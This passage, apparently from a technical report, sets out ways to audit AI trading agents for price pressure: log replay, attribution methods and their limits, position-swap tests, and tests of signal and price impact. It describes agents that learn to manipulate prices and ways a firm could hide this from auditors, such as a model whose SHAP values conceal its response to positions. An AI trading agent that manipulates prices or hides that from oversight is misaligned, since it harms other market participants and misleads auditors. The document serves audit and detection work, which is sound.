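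In one of Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 made-up data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. So for a trading agent, the auditor should compare the direction, size, price and timing of orders, and use differences in tool calls to find where two runs diverged. Khatchadourian doesn't propose a universal tolerance for differences between runs.

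A reasonable approach is to measure the randomness and set the limit in shares. Suppose 100 replays of the same log produce orders that average 20,000 shares, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The original 50,000-share order is 30 standard deviations away, so randomness can't explain it. A linked position of 1,000 shares would add only 500 shares, too few to detect in a single order. But over 400 orders, independent random differences would average out to within about 50 shares of zero, so an average excess of 500 would be detectable. If the linked position isn't always on the same side, the auditor needs the firm's position records to sort the orders by direction before averaging.

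### Knowledge stored in the model's weights

The log doesn't capture knowledge held in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) describes this knowledge as "invisible to data-pipeline audits". Replay can't reveal it either, because the replayed agent has the same weights and so gives the same order.

Zhu and colleagues tested how a model's existing associations with company names and dates affect its trading by hiding those details. Their agents traded the stocks in China's CSI 300 index under four conditions: real tickers and dates, tickers hidden, dates hidden, or both hidden. Aliases such as "asset_0006" replaced the tickers, and day numbers replaced the dates. The main tests used one model, Step-3.5-Flash, in ten periods of about 43 trading days, with five random seeds. In one version of the test, the agent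 received the list of stocks and its account details but no market data. With real tickers and dates, it still traded, for a median return of −0.16%. With both hidden, it held cash and returned zero. The trades must have come from what the model already associated with the names and dates.

When the agent also had price data and research tools, hiding names and dates changed its median return only from −2.11% to −1.83%, but it changed the reasons the agent gave. With real names, the agent justified buying a chipmaker partly by a jump in the share price on October 18, a date it could not have got from the data it received, whereas with aliases it cited only figures such as recent returns and volatility. In a smaller test of other models, Claude Opus 4.7 traded more than three times as much when names and dates were hidden, and it placed no orders on 2% of days, down from 20%.

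To check that the aliases worked, Zhu and colleagues asked ten language models to identify the stock and date in 200 disguised samples. The best model named the right stock on its first guess 3% of the time, compared with 0.3% by chance.

Hiding names removes legitimate knowledge as well as memorized prices. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that the same announcement can be bad news from a struggling retailer and good news from a profitable technology company. Li and colleagues found signs of this loss when they ranked 11 models by their risk-adjusted returns on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They compared the rankings for 2010–2020, which the models could have memorized, and 2025, which came after their training. Hiding names lowered the average correlation between the two rankings from 0.78 to 0.55. The correlation should have risen if hiding names removed only memorized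 outcomes.

They instead give the model a company and a date without any market data, estimate from its response what it remembers, and subtract the influence of that memory from its trading decisions. This raised the correlation to 0.85. They caution that the method removes only part of the memory, and they tested only fairly small models. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses a similar prompt, containing only the firm's name, ticker and a date, to measure how well a model remembers what happened.

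Researchers disagree about how much these memories matter. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a study in which models trained only on text from before each forecast date predicted returns from news about as well as a much larger conventional model, which suggests that the bias is modest in that setting. It also cites evidence that hiding names can do more harm than the bias it is meant to remove.

An agent trading live can't have memorized future prices, so memorized outcomes mainly mislead auditors who test it on old data. Habits learned from the firm's own trading are a more serious problem for a certificate. Suppose the firm trained the agent on past trades made while it always held a linked position equivalent to 60,000 shares. The agent could learn to buy 30,000 extra shares every time without receiving the position as an input. The log would still be complete, and every replay would still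 match. The firm should therefore also commit to a hash of the weights and keep records of the training data, especially any of its own trades and the positions it held when it made them.

### What firms have to keep now

Existing rules mostly cover orders. In the EU, the MiFID II directive requires high-frequency trading firms to keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancellations. The detailed rules, known as RTS 6, require firms to keep these records for five years and include a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. Firms that trade by algorithm must also record material changes to their software, including who made and approved them. A regulator can therefore find out which algorithm placed the 50,000-share order and when the firm last changed that algorithm, but the records don't include the 40-cent signal or anything else the algorithm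 received.

US rules are similar. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-3 requires broker-dealers to record the terms and times of their orders, and Rule 17a-4 requires them to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can erase or with an audit trail that can recreate the original. Rule 613 created the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders from origin to execution or cancellation across US stock and options markets. None of these rules requires firms to record the data that led to an order.

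For futures, the CFTC's Rule 1.35 comes closer to requiring a log of an agent's inputs. It requires many brokers and exchange members to keep written communications about prices and instructions that lead to a trade, which would cover some human instructions to an agent but not its data feeds or memory. In 2015 the CFTC proposed requiring some firms to keep their algorithms' source code available for inspection, though source code would reveal little about a learned rule. It withdrew the proposal in 2020.

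*AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026), an exploratory study by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, goes further by proposing minimum documentation standards for self-learning trading models. Firms would record model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective and human interventions. These records would help an auditor load the right model for a replay and find out whether someone had changed what it was rewarded for. Only the record of human interventions would capture anything that reached the agent while it was trading.

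The study also notes that RTS 6 already requires firms to be able to reconstruct trading decisions. A firm can hardly reconstruct a language model's decision without the prompt, so this duty arguably requires firms to log the model's inputs, even though the order records have no place for them. The AFM warns that firms may be unable to comply if their data vendors and model providers don't offer enough logging, version control or access to source data. A firm that wants a certificate would need to secure these in its contracts before the agent starts trading.

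## Attributing each order to the inputs

Once an auditor can replay the agent, the next step is to work out how much of each order came from each input. Suppose the agent in the running example has learned exactly the rule that is best for a trader with a linked position:

order = 50,000 × s + 0.5 × L

With a signal (s) of $0.40 and a linked position (L) of 60,000 shares, the agent buys 50,000 shares. A real auditor wouldn't know the agent's rule, but knowing it here lets us see what each method gets right.

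### Three ways to divide an order

The simplest method is to replay the agent with one input changed at a time. Setting the signal to zero reduces the order by 20,000 shares, and setting the position to zero reduces it by 30,000.

These amounts add up to the whole order only because the rule adds a separate quantity for each input. If the firm also caps every order at 40,000 shares, the agent now buys 40,000. It would buy 30,000 without the signal and 20,000 without the position, so the method attributes 10,000 shares to the signal and 20,000 to the position, leaving 10,000 unexplained.

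Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP. The method introduces the inputs one at a time, in every possible sequence, and averages what each input adds. For input i out of n, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

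The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the order the agent would place if it had only those inputs. In the capped example, the signal adds 20,000 shares if it comes first and 10,000 if it comes after the position, for an average of 15,000. The position adds 30,000 or 20,000, for an average of 25,000, so the total is now 40,000.

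SHAP assumes that the agent's order without a given input is well defined. But the agent needs a value for every input, so SHAP fills in the missing ones from reference data. It can draw a missing input from all its past values, or only from those that occurred alongside the current values of the inputs that are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

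The second approach could lead an auditor to accuse an honest agent. Suppose the firm's signals and linked positions both average zero, but a 40-cent signal always comes with a 60,000-share position. An agent that ignores the position buys 20,000 shares. The second approach credits the position with half of that order, or 10,000 shares, because the position alone is enough to predict it. The first approach correctly gives the position no credit, although the auditor has to replay combinations of signal and position that never occurred. The first approach is better for finding out what an order depended on.

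Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves all the inputs together in small steps from their baseline values to their actual ones. It adds up each input's contribution along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the order as a function of the inputs, x is the actual inputs, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1. In the capped example, the order reaches 40,000 shares at α = 0.8, and after that neither input changes it. Therefore, 0.8 × 20,000 = 16,000 shares are attributed to the signal and 0.8 × 30,000 = 24,000 to the position.

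| Method, with orders capped at 40,000 | Signal | Position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input changed at a time | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Shapley values | 15,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 16,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 |

None of these rows is a mistake. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive division with three properties they consider desirable, and Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar claim for integrated gradients. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claim about integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaced it with results based on different properties. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the choice between the two methods as somewhat subjective.

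For a trading agent, practical limits may decide the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values. Integrated gradients needs an order that varies smoothly with numerical inputs, which suits a small neural network. When a language model reads a headline and writes "buy 50,000", there is no obvious way to move gradually from no headline to the full one. Shapley values only require replaying the agent with different combinations of inputs, but an exact calculation for 12 inputs takes 4,096 combinations.

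### How the baseline can decide the verdict

Without the cap, all three methods credit each input with its weight in the rule multiplied by its distance from the baseline. The position's share of the order is therefore 0.5 × (60,000 − baseline position), which depends on the baseline position the auditor chooses.

| Baseline | Order at the baseline | Credited to signal | Credited to position |
|---|---|---|---|
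| No signal, no position | 0 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| No signal, position of 60,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| No signal, position of 100,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | −20,000 |

Suppose the auditor fails any agent whose position accounts for more than 5,000 shares of an order. This agent fails if the baseline is no position. If the firm usually holds 60,000 shares and the auditor uses that as the baseline, the agent passes with the same log and order. With a baseline of 100,000 shares, the position appears to have reduced the buying.

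The second baseline can arise without anyone cheating, because SHAP's reference data usually comes from the past. If the firm held 60,000 shares throughout the period covered, the average position in that data is 60,000.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the same problem outside finance. Changing only the baseline for integrated gradients changed which inputs appeared to matter to the same network. Both results were correct answers to different questions. For the trading agent, a baseline of 60,000 explains why the agent bought more today than it usually does with no news. The no-pressure claim is about how many fewer shares the agent would have bought without the position, which a baseline of zero measures.

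The auditor still has to choose a baseline when using standard tests to find the best attribution, because many of those tests replace the most important inputs with baseline values and measure how much the output changes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that changing the baseline can change which method scores best, even for linear models. It is better to set the baseline position to zero before seeing any results and to print it on the certificate. However, an agent trained only with large positions may behave erratically when its position is zero.

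### Three trained traders

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, from October 2026, applies SHAP to trading agents that include a "manipulator". The researchers trained three types of trader, which differed only in their rewards:

- The rational arbitrageur earned risk-adjusted returns, with penalties for volatility and for trading a lot.
- The manipulator received a bonus for turnover and cared mainly about the near future.
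- The herd-follower received a bonus for holding more when the price had been rising and less when it had been falling.

Each type learned with two reinforcement learning algorithms. DQN estimates how much each action will earn in the long run, while REINFORCE directly adjusts the probability of taking each action. The agents traded three cryptocurrencies, AAVE, Ethereum Classic (ETC) and SUI, using hourly prices. Every hour, an agent could buy, sell or hold, which left it with none, half or all of its money invested. The researchers averaged the absolute SHAP values of each input over the test period and listed the three inputs with the highest averages.

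| Trader | Top three inputs |
|---|---|
| Rational arbitrageur | Fall from the 7-day high, return on the other two assets, time of day |
| Manipulator | Short-term volatility, time of day, current position |
| Herd-follower | 24-hour momentum, 4-hour momentum, time of day |

Current position ranks among the top three inputs only for the manipulator. The study's design provides a simpler explanation for this than manipulation. The manipulator earns its bonus by changing its position, and an agent that is already fully invested can do that only by selling. Its best action therefore depends on its position even without manipulation, so the ranking on its own is not a reliable signature for an auditor.

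None of the agents could have profited from price pressure, because their trades didn't move prices and they had no linked positions. All three types also paid trading costs, so each had some reason to take its current position into account. A list of the top three inputs doesn't show whether position ranked just below them for the agents whose lists left it out.

The study is also a pilot. Its methods section describes five training runs per configuration, but its results and limitations sections report only one. On AAVE and SUI, the arbitrageur trained with REINFORCE learned never to invest, which the researchers treat as a training failure.

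### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

An attribution compares the agent's order with the order it would place at the baseline, but an auditor often has other questions, such as what the agent would have done with a slightly larger position. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can be useless for such questions.

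Three hypothetical agents add shares to their orders because of a linked position. Each adds nothing when the position is zero and 30,000 shares when it is 60,000.

- Agent A adds half a share for every share of the position.
- Agent B adds three shares for every share of the position until it has added 30,000, and then no more.
- Agent C adds one share for every share of the position up to 45,000, and then takes one off for every further share.

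With a baseline of zero, SHAP and integrated gradients attribute 30,000 shares of the order to the position in all three cases. But if the position grew from 60,000 to 61,000, agent A would buy 500 more shares, agent B's order would not change, and agent C would buy 1,000 fewer.

The theorem generalizes this to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

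Suppose someone uses the attribution alone to decide which of two behaviors a model has near the actual input. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the suspected behavior in a model that has it, and specificity is the probability of clearing a model that doesn't, both in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A test guaranteed to catch 90% of agents that respond to their position could clear as few as 10% of those that don't, which is no better than flagging 90% of all agents at random.

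The proof requires inputs that vary continuously, a baseline that includes values away from the actual input, and a class of models flexible enough to change slope between the two. Neural networks usually meet the last condition, but linear models don't. The attributions for the linear rule in the running example are therefore reliable, though an auditor would have to establish that the agent's rule was linear before relying on them.

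A worst-case theorem might not matter much in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if the output was sensitive to an input, and which way to change an input to raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the actual input sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

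Their alternative is to run the model many times on altered inputs. This works if there is a limit to how fast the output can change with the input. Any sizable effect must then extend over a range of inputs, so enough random trials will find it. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

Testing a single input takes far fewer replays. Suppose the agent's order changes by at most one share for each one-share change in its position, and the auditor wants to detect any effect of at least 3,000 shares on the order for positions between zero and 60,000 shares. Unless such an effect lies near an end of that range, it spans at least 6,000 shares of position. Each randomly chosen position therefore has at least a one-in-ten chance of revealing it, and 30 replays would find it 96% of the time if the agent's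 orders have no randomness of their own. But an agent that responded only when its position was between 41,000 and 41,010 shares would break the assumption, and the replays would probably miss the effect.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly adds to the doubts about attribution. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. By this standard, SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. They suggest that a developer could make explanations informative by guaranteeing that the model is simple, or that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. For example, a trading firm could guarantee that an attribution holds for every position between −100,000 and 100,000 shares, and an auditor could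 check this by replay.

Averaging attributions over many orders doesn't solve the problem. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a model that depends on an input whose SHAP value is zero for every realistic case. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs, where the model's designer can choose outputs that cancel the effect. A firm could use this method to hide its agent's response to positions. Shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating SHAP values prevents this, because the average then includes the unrealistic combinations.

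Rankings like those of the three traders may also change when the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Four-hour and 24-hour momentum overlap, so a second training run might have reversed their order. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves some inputs tied. The average is useful to a researcher studying a training method, but it may not reflect the one agent that traded, which is the agent an auditor has to certify.

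### The position-swap test

For the no-pressure claim, the auditor can skip the division of credit and test the position directly. The position-swap test replays the agent with the position changed and everything else fixed:

1. Choose a logged order and load the version of the agent that placed it.
2. Replace the linked position with several others, such as zero and −60,000 shares. Change any profit, margin or memory entries that state the position, so that the agent doesn't receive contradictory figures. Leave the news and market data alone.
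3. Replay the agent many times with each position and compare the average orders.

In the running example, the agent buys 50,000 shares with the original position and 20,000 with no position. With a position of −60,000, it sells 10,000 shares despite the good news. An honest agent would buy 20,000 shares in all three cases. The firm's usual position doesn't affect the result, because the auditor reports the orders themselves instead of their distance from a baseline.

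The test also measures what the agent does, which its explanations may not reflect. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) reports that language-model traders cite news more often than they cite their positions, but this finding is about their stated reasons and does not show what their orders depended on.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) includes an experiment much like a position swap. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made trading decisions in 108 situations, three times each. In every situation the model held 300 shares, either just bought or at a 3% loss. The situations also varied the stock, the recent price change and whether there was a bad headline.

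For two of the three models, the same market data led to different orders depending on the state of the position. With no headline and a 6% price fall, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when it was holding at a loss. After some falls, Gemini bought more shares in up to 67% of cases if it had just bought, but sold in up to 33% if it was holding at a loss. The third model, Luna, never traded without a headline.

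The effect of a swap has to stand out from the random variation in a language model's orders. Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, measured that variation for Steward, a language-model system that traded a simulated account at live prices for five months. They replayed recorded mornings with the prompt unchanged and with one instruction added. The instruction made no more difference than running the model again.

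That experiment took 35 runs and cost $17. At the same price per run, testing three positions with 100 replays each would cost about $150, while the 20,000 runs in Bilodeau and colleagues' example would cost nearly $10,000.

The auditor can also test positions much larger than the firm's own. Replaying the agent with a linked position of 60,000 shares instead of 1,000 increases the effect from 500 shares to 30,000, provided the agent follows the same rule at both sizes.

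A swap test of single orders could miss effects that build up over time. Steward's decisions on any one morning hardly changed when Feng and colleagues removed its shared memory, which included the entry date of each holding and the reason for buying it. They concluded that the memory matters mainly for continuity from day to day. The auditor should therefore also replay whole trading episodes, updating the position after each simulated order. The auditor also has to correct the logged prices, because they reflect what the agent originally bought. If the replayed agent buys 30,000 fewer shares in its first order, later prices should be 30 cents lower than logged.

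A swap changes only the position figures that the auditor knows about, but the agent may also have learned to infer its position from other inputs.

### Buying or selling when long

An order can depend on the agent's position even if the agent wasn't applying price pressure. Market makers, for example, watch their positions because they don't want to be left with a large holding if the price falls. When a market maker is long, meaning that it gains if the price rises, it sells to control its inventory. An agent applying price pressure instead buys when it is long, because the purchase raises the value of what it already holds.

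The auditor can tell them apart by the sign of the effect. The table lists the orders of three agents with the same 40-cent signal. The agent that controls inventory reduces its position by a tenth with each order.

| Position in the replay | Ignores position | Controls inventory | Applies price pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long 60,000 shares | buys 20,000 | buys 14,000 | buys 50,000 |
| None | buys 20,000 | buys 20,000 | buys 20,000 |
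| Short 60,000 shares | buys 20,000 | buys 26,000 | sells 10,000 |

The good news leads all three agents to buy when long, so the check is whether they buy more or less than they would with no position. By this check, DeepSeek's sales of losing shares look like risk control, since the model was long and sold. The check doesn't work on the results for the three trained traders because the researchers averaged absolute values, which discarded the sign.

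The sign of the position, L, has to reflect how the position's value changes with the share price, whatever the firm's records call it. For example, a firm that owns put options (rights to sell) may describe itself as long puts, but it gains when the share price falls, so L is negative and price pressure would mean selling.

A currency dealer who prehedges is harder to classify. The firm's records may show the pounds it owes the client as a short position. Buying pounds before filling the client's order then passes the sign check as ordinary risk control, even though the dealer gains by pushing up the client's rate.

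The check can also wrongly suggest pressure, because some traders add to a holding that is doing well in the expectation that the trend will continue, so they also buy more when they are long. To tell the two apart, the auditor can leave the agent's shares alone and change only a linked position, such as a cash-settled swap on the same share, then replay the order as if the swap's final payment were already fixed. If the agent was buying to raise that payment, the extra 30,000 shares should disappear, because buying them would no longer affect it. If they remain, the agent may be following a habit it learned in training, but the signal still doesn't explain them.

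## Testing whether the information justified the order

Replay shows which inputs an order depended on, but not whether the 40-cent signal was accurate or whether good news of that size justified buying 50,000 shares. To judge that, the auditor has to compare the agent's signals and orders with what happened in the market. The auditor can then test whether the signals predicted value, whether the price impact lasted, and whether the size and timing of the orders fit the information.

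### Did the signal predict value?

Auditors can't test whether an order was informed by checking whether the price rose after the agent bought, because the agent's own buying raises the price. Suppose an agent with no information tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell 20,000 shares. If each order moves the price by 20 cents in the direction of the trade, the agent appears to have predicted a 20-cent move.

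The auditor can exclude the agent's own impact by comparing its signals with later fundamentals, meaning facts about the asset that don't normally depend on trading, such as the company's earnings or the repayment of a bond. If a bidder later buys the whole company for $100.40 a share in cash, the 40-cent signal was right, whatever the agent's orders did to the price in between. But fundamentals are scarce, since most companies report earnings at most four times a year. The auditor also needs a rule for converting an earnings surprise into a change in value, and should preferably fix it before anyone sees the results.

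The other way is to withhold some orders at random. The agent calculates and logs its order, and a separate program then decides at random whether to send it. If the program withholds the order, the agent has no effect on the price, so any later move in the order's direction reflects prediction. The program has to decide after the agent has committed to the order. Otherwise the firm could withhold orders only when it had other reasons to expect the price to move the right way. The program also has to withhold matching orders from the firm's other agents, because their trades would push the price the same way and make the signal look accurate.

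Withholding the agent's orders to test a signal can also lead the auditor to reject a good one. If only the agent has the information when the auditor stops measuring, the price will not have moved to reflect it. The auditor should therefore keep measuring until the information becomes public.

The number of trades needed depends on the agent's edge, which is the average amount by which value differs from the price before the trade, in the direction the agent traded. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an edge that exists, the formula is

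n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise / edge)²

Here, noise is the standard deviation of everything else that affects a single trade's result. With an edge of 5 cents and noise of $1, n is 7.84 × 400, or about 3,100 trades.

| Edge per share | Trades needed, with $1 of noise |
|---|---|
| 40 cents | 50 |
| 20 cents | 200 |
| 10 cents | 780 |
| 5 cents | 3,100 |
| 1 cent | 78,000 |

If the auditor forgot to exclude price impact, the coin-tossing agent would need only about 200 trades to pass, while an agent that has a real 5-cent edge and trades in small quantities would need 3,100.

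These figures assume that the trades are independent. If the agent trades the same share ten times in a day and the auditor measures every trade against the same later price, the results will be similar. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group of ten, the auditor needs 5.5 times as many trades, or about 17,000. Waiting for fundamentals adds noise. If a day's unrelated news moves the price by $1, 20 days of it will typically move the price by about $4.50, and the auditor will need about 63,000 trades. Subtracting the movement of the market and the industry reduces the noise, and halving the noise cuts the number of trades needed to a quarter.

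The firm loses the expected profit on each order it withholds. In the running example, the best order for a 5-cent signal is 2,500 shares, with an expected profit of $62.50, so withholding 3,100 such orders would cost the firm about $194,000. Withholding one order in ten instead of one in two would spread the same cost over a longer period.

Passing the test shows that the agent's signals are informative on average, but today's signal may still be uninformative. A firm that tests 20 worthless signals at the 5% level should expect one to pass, so it has to name the signal before the test begins.

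More seriously, an agent can pass the test while applying price pressure. In the running example, signals have a standard deviation of $1, and an honest agent's trades are in the right direction by an average of 80 cents a share. The agent with a linked position of 60,000 shares sells only when the signal is below −60 cents, so it sometimes buys on bad news, but its trades are still in the right direction by an average of 67 cents a share. Passing the test therefore establishes the information claim but provides almost no evidence for the no-pressure claim.

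### Did the impact last?

If a purchase reflects good news, the price should stay up. If the purchase doesn't reflect good news, other traders should eventually notice that nothing has changed and sell, bringing the price back down. This suggests a test that needs only market data, not access to the agent.

The standard method comes from Hasbrouck (1991), in *Measuring the Information Content of Stock Trades*. It uses two equations, estimated together from a long record of trades:

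rₜ = Σ aᵢ rₜ₋ᵢ + Σ bᵢ qₜ₋ᵢ + eₜ

qₜ = Σ cᵢ rₜ₋ᵢ + Σ dᵢ qₜ₋ᵢ + wₜ

In these equations, r is the change in the midpoint between the bid and the offer after each trade, and q is the size of the trade, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The first equation predicts price changes from earlier price changes and from current and earlier trades. The second predicts trades from earlier price changes and trades, because purchases tend to follow purchases. The leftover term w is the part of a trade that could not be predicted from this history. Only this part can carry new information, since prices already reflect the rest.

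To measure permanent impact, the auditor feeds one unexpected purchase into the equations, runs them forward and adds up the resulting price changes. If the midpoint jumps by 20 cents and settles 12 cents above where it started, 12 cents of the impact is permanent and 8 cents is temporary. In Hasbrouck's sample of New York Stock Exchange shares, a trade's full impact came only after a delay, and trades in smaller companies appeared to carry more private information. To test one agent, the auditor would give its trades their own coefficients.

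Kyle's model shows a weakness in this test. The market maker can't tell the 30,000 shares of price pressure from informed buying, so the price stays up until the share's value becomes public. In the running example, the 50,000-share order raises the price to $100.50 on average, and the price settles at $100.40 when the good news comes out. Four-fifths of the impact lasts, even though three-fifths of the order was price pressure.

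The pressure does show up over many orders if the linked position stays the same. Good and bad signals cancel out, but the agent buys an extra 30,000 shares each time, so the price falls back by an average of 30 cents when the value becomes known. In the model, about 45 orders would be enough to detect this. If the linked position changes sides, the auditor needs the firm's position records, as with averages over replays.

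### Impact without information

Some researchers doubt that lasting impact has much to do with information at all. The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and his co-authors have argued for years that impact is largely mechanical, meaning that orders move prices by using up the available supply of buyers or sellers. Their main evidence concerns metaorders, which are large orders that a trader splits into many small ones. The impact of a metaorder grows roughly with the square root of its size:

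impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the share's daily volatility, and Y is a constant close to 1. For a $100 share with daily volatility of $2 and volume of 2 million shares, buying 20,000 shares raises the price by about 20 cents. Buying four times as many shares only doubles the impact.

Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), including Bouchaud, tested the mechanical view in *The "Double" Square-Root Law*. They used Tokyo Stock Exchange records from 2012 to 2018 that identify the trader behind each order, and scrambled the identities to build artificial metaorders from unrelated traders' orders. No single trader's information could have motivated these metaorders, yet their impact followed the same square-root law as that of real ones. The group concluded that impact is essentially mechanical.

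Economists can reply that Kyle's model also predicts equal impact from informed and uninformed orders. *How Efficiency Shapes Market Impact* (Farmer, Gerig and colleagues, 2013) also derives a square-root law from a theory in which trading reflects information. The scrambling result therefore counts against theories in which other traders recognize an informed metaorder as it unfolds, but it is easier to reconcile with the idea that every order moves the price because other traders fear it may be informed.

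An auditor doesn't need to settle this, because on either view the price impact of one anonymous order provides very little evidence about whether the person or agent who placed it was informed.

The result also depends on how long the auditor waits for the price to fall back. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2018), in *Slow Decay of Impact in Equity Markets*, studied more than 8 million metaorders from institutional investors in US shares. About two-thirds of the peak impact remained at the end of the day, and it kept declining for about 50 days without reaching zero. An auditor who checked the price after an hour could mistake slowly fading pressure for information. By day 50, price moves caused by other news would hide the effect of any single order.

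Some uninformed impact may hardly fade. Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, estimate that moving $1 into the US stock market raises its total value by about $5, which they attribute to funds with fixed mandates. Suppose a fund has to keep 80% of its money in shares and the rest in bonds. If share prices rise by 10%, the fund's total wealth and its target for shares both rise by 8%, so it sells only about 2% of its shares. If most investors behave this way, prices have to rise by about 5% before they will sell 1% of their shares. The price rises without any news, and it stays up because nobody has a strong reason to push it back.

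The estimate is for the market as a whole. Buying a single stock should have a smaller effect, because it is easier to replace with a similar one. But the estimate suggests that a price can stay up long after a purchase that was not based on information.

### When the price changes the value

Manipulation can even change what the share is worth. In Goldstein and Guembel's *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (2008), managers deciding whether to invest in a project look to their company's share price for information they don't have. A speculator trades in two rounds and may or may not know whether the project is good.

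Suppose the speculator knows nothing and sells short, which means selling borrowed shares to buy them back later at a lower price. The managers see the price fall, infer that an informed trader has bad news about the project, and cancel it. If the project was worth $2 a share, canceling it makes the company worth $2 a share less, and the speculator buys the shares back cheaply.

This manipulation would pass both tests described so far, because the price fell and stayed down, and later fundamentals confirmed that the company was worth less. The input log would reveal the manipulation, because the log would contain no bad news about the project. Withholding orders at random would also help reveal it, since the project would go ahead whenever the program withheld the sale.

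The same manipulation doesn't work with purchases. An uninformed buyer who pushes the price up may persuade managers to invest in a bad project, which reduces the value of the shares the buyer now holds. An auditor who suspects this kind of manipulation should therefore look at sales, particularly when the company is about to make a large decision.

Feedback from prices can also make an honest agent look wrong. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang point out in *Feedback Effects* that managers who learn from prices make better decisions, which makes buying on good news more profitable and selling on bad news less profitable. If an agent sells because it knows that a project is bad, the managers may cancel the project and save the company money. The agent's prediction then appears wrong, even though its sale prompted the managers to cancel the project.

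### Did the size fit the information?

The most direct test compares the agent's order for 50,000 shares with the information-only order for 20,000, which leaves an excess of 30,000.

The result is sensitive to the price impact, λ, that the auditor assumes. The information-only order is s/(2λ), so it doubles if the actual impact is half the assumed value.

| Impact per 1,000 shares | Information-only order | Excess in an order for 50,000 |
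|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 cent | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 cents | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.4 cents | 50,000 | none |

A firm accused of price pressure will therefore argue that the market was deeper than the auditor thinks. The estimated excess also depends on how impact grows with order size. Under the square-root law, each additional share moves the price by less than the one before. If impact follows that law and 20,000 shares still move the price by 20 cents, the information-only order is about 35,600 shares and the excess is about 14,400.

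Randomly withholding orders can narrow the range, since the difference in price between sent and withheld orders directly measures impact. Suppose the firm sends 3,100 orders for 20,000 shares and withholds another 3,100. With $1 of noise, the estimate would be 20 cents, give or take 5 cents. The information-only order for a 40-cent signal would be between 16,000 and 27,000 shares, which leaves an excess of at least 23,000. The firm's argument about market depth would fail, at least if impact is proportional to order size.

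An oversized order can also be an honest mistake. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) points out that computer scientists have generally trained trading agents on fixed historical prices, as if the agents were too small to affect the market. An agent trained this way doesn't learn to reduce its orders to limit their effect on the price. In the running example, it might keep buying until the price reached $100.40, which takes 40,000 shares. The extra 20,000 would come from ignoring its own impact. A position swap would confirm this because the order would be the same with any linked position.

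The auditor should also check what price impact the agent expected. Many trading systems forecast the cost of an order before sending it, and the log should include that forecast. If the agent mistakenly forecast half the true impact, that error would explain an order for 40,000 shares. But a firm could set the forecast low on purpose to excuse large orders, so the auditor has to compare past forecasts with the orders' actual impact.

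A simpler check, which doesn't require an estimate of impact, is to compare the average price the agent paid with the value its information implied. A trader who expects to profit from information alone has no reason to pay more for a share than that value. The agent in the running example pays an average of $100.50 for shares it values at $100.40. If this happens repeatedly, noise can't explain it. However, the check misses smaller linked positions. If the linked position were 30,000 shares, the agent would buy 35,000 shares at an average of $100.35, which is still below its valuation. In this market, the agent overpays on average only when the linked position exceeds 40,000 shares.

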